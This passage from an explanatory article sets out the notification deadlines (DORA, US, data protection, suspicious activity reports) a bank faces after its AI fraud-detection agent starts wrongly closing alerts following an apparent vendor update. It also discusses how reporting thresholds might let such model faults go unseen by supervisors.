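| Tue 17 Nov, noon | DORA: initial notification | Possibly, because of the duration and the leaked data |
| Wed 18 Nov | The bank's own report to the vendor | Yes, by the bank's choice or under its contract |
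| Wed 18 Nov, 10 p.m. | United States: 36-hour notice | Probably not, because nothing materially disrupts the bank |
| Thu 19 Nov, noon | EU and British data protection law: notify the data protection authority within 72 hours | Probably, if the leak is a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put the customers at risk |
| Fri 20 Nov, noon | DORA: intermediate report | Only if the incident is major |
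| Fri 20 Nov | The date by which the bank asked the vendor to answer | Not a legal deadline |
| Mon 30 Nov | Singapore: analysis of the cause | Only if the first notice was due |
| Fri 18 Dec | United States: suspicious activity reports on frauds that staff find when they reopen alerts on 18 November | Yes, for each case that meets the reporting criteria |
| Sun 20 Dec | DORA: final report | Only if the incident is major |

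DORA's first deadline is 24 hours after awareness or 4 hours after classification, whichever is earlier, which here means noon on Tuesday rather than 2 p.m. The time of awareness may be disputed. If an automated alarm about the new database had gone unread since 10 November, a supervisor could ask why the bank counts the 24 hours from the 16th.

Suspicious activity reports are easy to forget because they concern customers' payments rather than the AI system. American banks generally have 30 days to file a report after first detecting the facts that justify it. An AI agent that wrongly closes alerts delays that detection, and staff who reopen hundreds of alerts at once may face hundreds of deadlines in the same month.

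Most of the early notices fall due before the vendor has to answer, so the bank would have to send them without knowing whether the weights, the serving software or a filter had changed. That is acceptable in a first notice, as long as the bank doesn't present the vendor's update as the confirmed cause. The bank needs to know whether the vendor kept the 540 records sooner than it needs the explanation of the missed alerts, because the answer affects the data protection notice due on Thursday. A bank that negotiates a response time with a vendor should base it on the earliest legal deadline that depends on the vendor's answer.

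### Where an observation reaches no authority

If the case involved no customer records and the agent only missed more fraud, a US bank would probably have no incident to notify under the 36-hour rule. In the EU, the incident might not be major, and might not even count as an ICT-related incident. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't cover a fraud agent, and the vendor would have nothing to report under the laws for AI developers. Only Britain's general duty could easily cover the fault, and only if it threatened customers seriously enough.

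If a fault falls below a bank's reporting threshold, the vendor may be the only outside organisation that hears about it. If forty banks use the same model and each misses seven more alerts a day, the 280 additional missed alerts could matter to a supervisor, even though no single bank has crossed a threshold. Examiners might find out by asking each bank, but usually months later and with each bank describing the fault differently.

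The thresholds are useful because a law that required a notice for every behaviour change would flood supervisors with unimportant notices, especially since many banks can't yet distinguish a change from ordinary variation. Lowering the 36-hour rule's threshold would probably make urgent notices harder to spot. A periodic return would suit this kind of fault better, with each bank listing its confirmed behaviour changes, the model version and the dates. Supervisors already collect confidential data from rival banks, so they could compare the returns without the competition-law problems that banks face when they share results directly.

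Until such a return exists, a bank can voluntarily report a fault to its supervisor. Some will hesitate, because a voluntary report could invite an examination while a competitor with weaker monitoring reports nothing. The bank that noticed the fault has better evidence than most that its controls work, but the examiner may not agree.
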